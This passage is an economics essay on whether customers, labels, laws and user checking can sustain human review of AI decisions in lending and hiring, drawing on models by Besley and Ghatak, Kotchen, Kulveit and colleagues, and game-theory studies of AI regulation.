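Competition also keeps ethical firms from providing more of the public good. Up to a point, all the caring customers would be better off if every ethical firm provided more. But a rival could then offer slightly less at a lower price, and each customer would switch while counting on the others to keep paying.

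These figures assume that ethical firms keep their promises. Besley and Ghatak also consider firms that stay honest only to protect their reputation, as in Klein and Leffler's model. With a 10% yearly chance of exposure, a review that costs $5 has to sell for $7.63, and at that price the 100 customers would fund about 6.6 hours instead of 10.

A weak law might not increase the total amount of review. Suppose the firms have 1,000 customers, including the 100 who care, and a new law requires 36 seconds of review for each customer, or 10 hours in total. In the model, the ethical firms respond by cutting the review they provide, so the total stays at 10 hours and the other customers pay for most of it. Only a stricter law would raise the total. The public could even be worse off, because 1,000 reviews of 36 seconds would probably catch fewer errors than the 100 six-minute reviews they replaced.

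### When a better product replaces a donation

Customers who care about a cause can also donate to it. Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, showed that selling these people a "green" product can leave the cause with less support than before. Chan and Kotchen (2012), in *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption*, set out a simple version. A customer divides a budget between an ordinary product (*c*), a donation (*d*) and a green product (*g*). Each dollar spent on the ordinary product gives one unit of private benefit, and each dollar donated gives one unit of public benefit. A dollar spent on the green product gives *α* units of private benefit and *β* units of public benefit, so the customer ends up with

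private benefit = *c* + *αg*

and contributes

public benefit = *d* + *βg*

Both *α* and *β* are below one, but they add up to more than one, or nobody would buy the green product.

As an example, take a customer with $100 to divide between financial services and a charity that monitors AI. A new reviewed service gives 0.9 units of service and 0.2 units of oversight per dollar. The result depends on how willing the customer is to accept more of one thing in place of the other:

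| Situation | Spending | Service | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reviewed service exists | $50 on ordinary service, $50 donated | 50 | 50 |
| Afterwards, if the customer trades one for the other fairly easily | $66 on reviewed service, $34 donated | 60 | 47 |
| Afterwards, if the customer insists on equal amounts | $59 on reviewed service, $41 donated | 53 | 53 |

In the middle row, the customer cuts the donation by $16, but the reviewed service supplies only 13 units of oversight to replace it. The customer is happier, but the public has less oversight. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) gives the example of shoppers who cover the higher prices of green products with money they would have donated, and notes that Kotchen's result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing shoppers.

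This is probably a small problem for human review today. Few borrowers donate to organizations that monitor AI, so choosing a reviewed loan would replace few donations. A bigger danger, which the model doesn't cover, is that people who can buy review for themselves may care less whether the law requires it for everyone else.

A label can also take green products away from people who used to buy them without looking for them, which *When Green Markets Backfire* calls demand displacement. Once shoppers can identify green goods, those who care about the environment buy them up, and if supply is limited, the rest end up with more harmful goods.

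Something similar could happen inside a lender whose reviewers can check only one file in five. Suppose they have been checking the most doubtful fifth, which contains half of the AI's errors. If they catch three-quarters of the errors in those files, they correct 37.5% of all errors. The lender then starts selling review to one customer in five and moves its reviewers to those customers' files. Unless those files are unusually prone to AI errors, the reviewers now correct only 15% of all errors. The lender could avoid this by hiring more reviewers.

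### Fair trade and organic food

Fair-trade and organic labels give some idea of how large an ethical market can get. People's stated intentions are usually a poor guide. Besley and Ghatak cite British data in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only about 5% consistently bought green and ethical products.

| Product | Approximate market share |
|---|---|
| Fairtrade roast and ground coffee, Britain, around 2007 | 18% |
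| Fairtrade bananas, Britain, around 2007 | 4% |
| Fairtrade bananas, Britain, early 2020s | 33% |
| Organic food, United States, 2024 | 6% |
| Organic food, Denmark, 2023 | 12% |

Much of the growth in Fairtrade bananas came from British supermarkets such as Sainsbury's and Waitrose switching all their bananas to Fairtrade. Their customers then bought Fairtrade bananas without having to choose them or even notice the label. A large company that insisted on human review for everyone it serves could similarly achieve more than a label that customers have to look for.

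Organic fruit and vegetables cost American shoppers roughly 50% more than conventional ones in 2025. But many people buy organic food because they think it is healthier or tastes better, so anyone judging by its sales would overestimate how much people will pay to help others.

Fair trade is a better comparison, since most of the benefit is meant to go to farmers. In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Jens Hainmueller and colleagues reported an experiment in 26 American grocery stores in which a fair-trade label raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10%. Sales of the more expensive labeled coffee held steady when the stores raised its price by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30% when its price rose by 9%. So some shoppers will pay a little extra for an ethical label, but many who like the label stop buying the product when its price rises.

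A borrower is more likely to compare the price of a $5 human review with the cost of the loan than with the 10-cent cost of an AI decision. On a loan with $2,000 of interest, the review adds 0.25% to the interest cost, far less than the premium on organic vegetables. It would be harder to make borrowers care about the people the review helps, because a lender would have to explain why the public needs people who can check AI, while a coffee company can print a farmer's photograph on the packet.

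### Consumers as a check on AI

Kulveit and colleagues write that people deliberately steer the economy in ways such as buying according to their values, boycotting, striking and choosing an employer. They think people influence it more without trying, because companies need workers and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labor about 60%.

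If AI replaced most human labor, people would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence as consumers. Suppose consumers responsible for a fifth of consumer spending refused to deal with companies that let AI decide alone. Their spending would equal 14% of GDP if consumer spending were 70% of GDP, but only 4% if it fell to 20%. AI might also make more of the remaining purchases, which would then reflect people's preferences less closely.

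One reply is that somebody has to own the AI companies. If people do, they receive the profits, and companies still have to sell people what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through shares or government payments. But they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares are also unevenly distributed, so income from them might do little for borrowers who own none.

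A better reply, at least for human review, is that a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. A borrower who can afford $5 for review can buy it no matter how much AI companies spend on data centers. But consumers would lose influence over the rest of the economy, including companies that mostly sell to each other.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people losing their incomes could vote for restrictions on AI. They would also buy less, which could leave companies with less money to invest in it.

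Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible restriction on AI, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the harder firms will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. The employer in the earlier example would lose $2 on each legally required review, so it would have a reason to make those reviews a formality.

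The argument about consumers mainly concerns a future in which people have lost most of their economic power. Job applicants and insured patients already have little power over how AI evaluates them, because someone else chooses the system.

### Users who check before they trust

Several researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study whether users can keep AI developers honest by withholding their trust. In these models, people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best choice.

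*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators who decide whether to pay for enforcement. In the basic version, regulators receive their funding whenever users adopt AI, even if they enforce nothing. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop paying for safety. Users adopt the unsafe AI only if it is better for them than using no AI.

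Outcomes improve when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, because a regulator that does nothing then loses its funding. In the simulations, funding is worth 4 units to a regulator. When enforcement costs 0.5 units, a regulator facing only safe developers gains by enforcing as long as more than one user in eight is willing to adopt AI. Safe development and full adoption can follow. When enforcement costs 5 units, the system breaks down because enforcement costs more than the funding it protects. The model doesn't let users choose between rival AI systems, so it can't represent a borrower who leaves one lender for another that reviews its decisions.

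In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, trust means checking less often. Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Adoption earns the developer 4 units a round, safety costs 0.5, and in one set of simulations the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. The developer's average earnings per round depend on what users do:

| Users | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
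|---|---|---|
| Adopt without checking | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Check every round and leave after a bad one | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If every user belongs to one of these two groups, safety is more profitable once about 11% of users check. Checking also has a spillover benefit, because the users who check protect all the others. Each user would therefore prefer to leave it to somebody else.

In the simulations, which also include users who check only occasionally, all developers become safe when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.5 units, users check less once AI is safe, developers start cutting corners on safety, users check more again, and the cycle repeats. At a cost of 1 unit, users stop checking, developers take advantage of this, and eventually nobody adopts AI. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers safe even if users don't check, but Bashir and colleagues conclude that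 checking should still cost little enough for users to do it occasionally.

These simulations use numbers that the researchers chose, and real users, or AI models acting as users, may behave differently. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models playing a similar game were less trusting than the mathematical model predicted, and making trust conditional sometimes led to worse results.

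Borrowers can't check for themselves whether a person reviewed a decision, so this kind of discipline would work for human review only if an auditor made it easy for them to find out.

Cheaper checks might not help job applicants. An employer whose AI rejects good applicants still gets a quick, cheap shortlist, so the AI is worth using even without review. When unsafe AI still benefits its users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, the model has a stable outcome in which everyone adopts the AI and developers never make it safe. Applicants don't appear in the model because they never decide whether to adopt the system.
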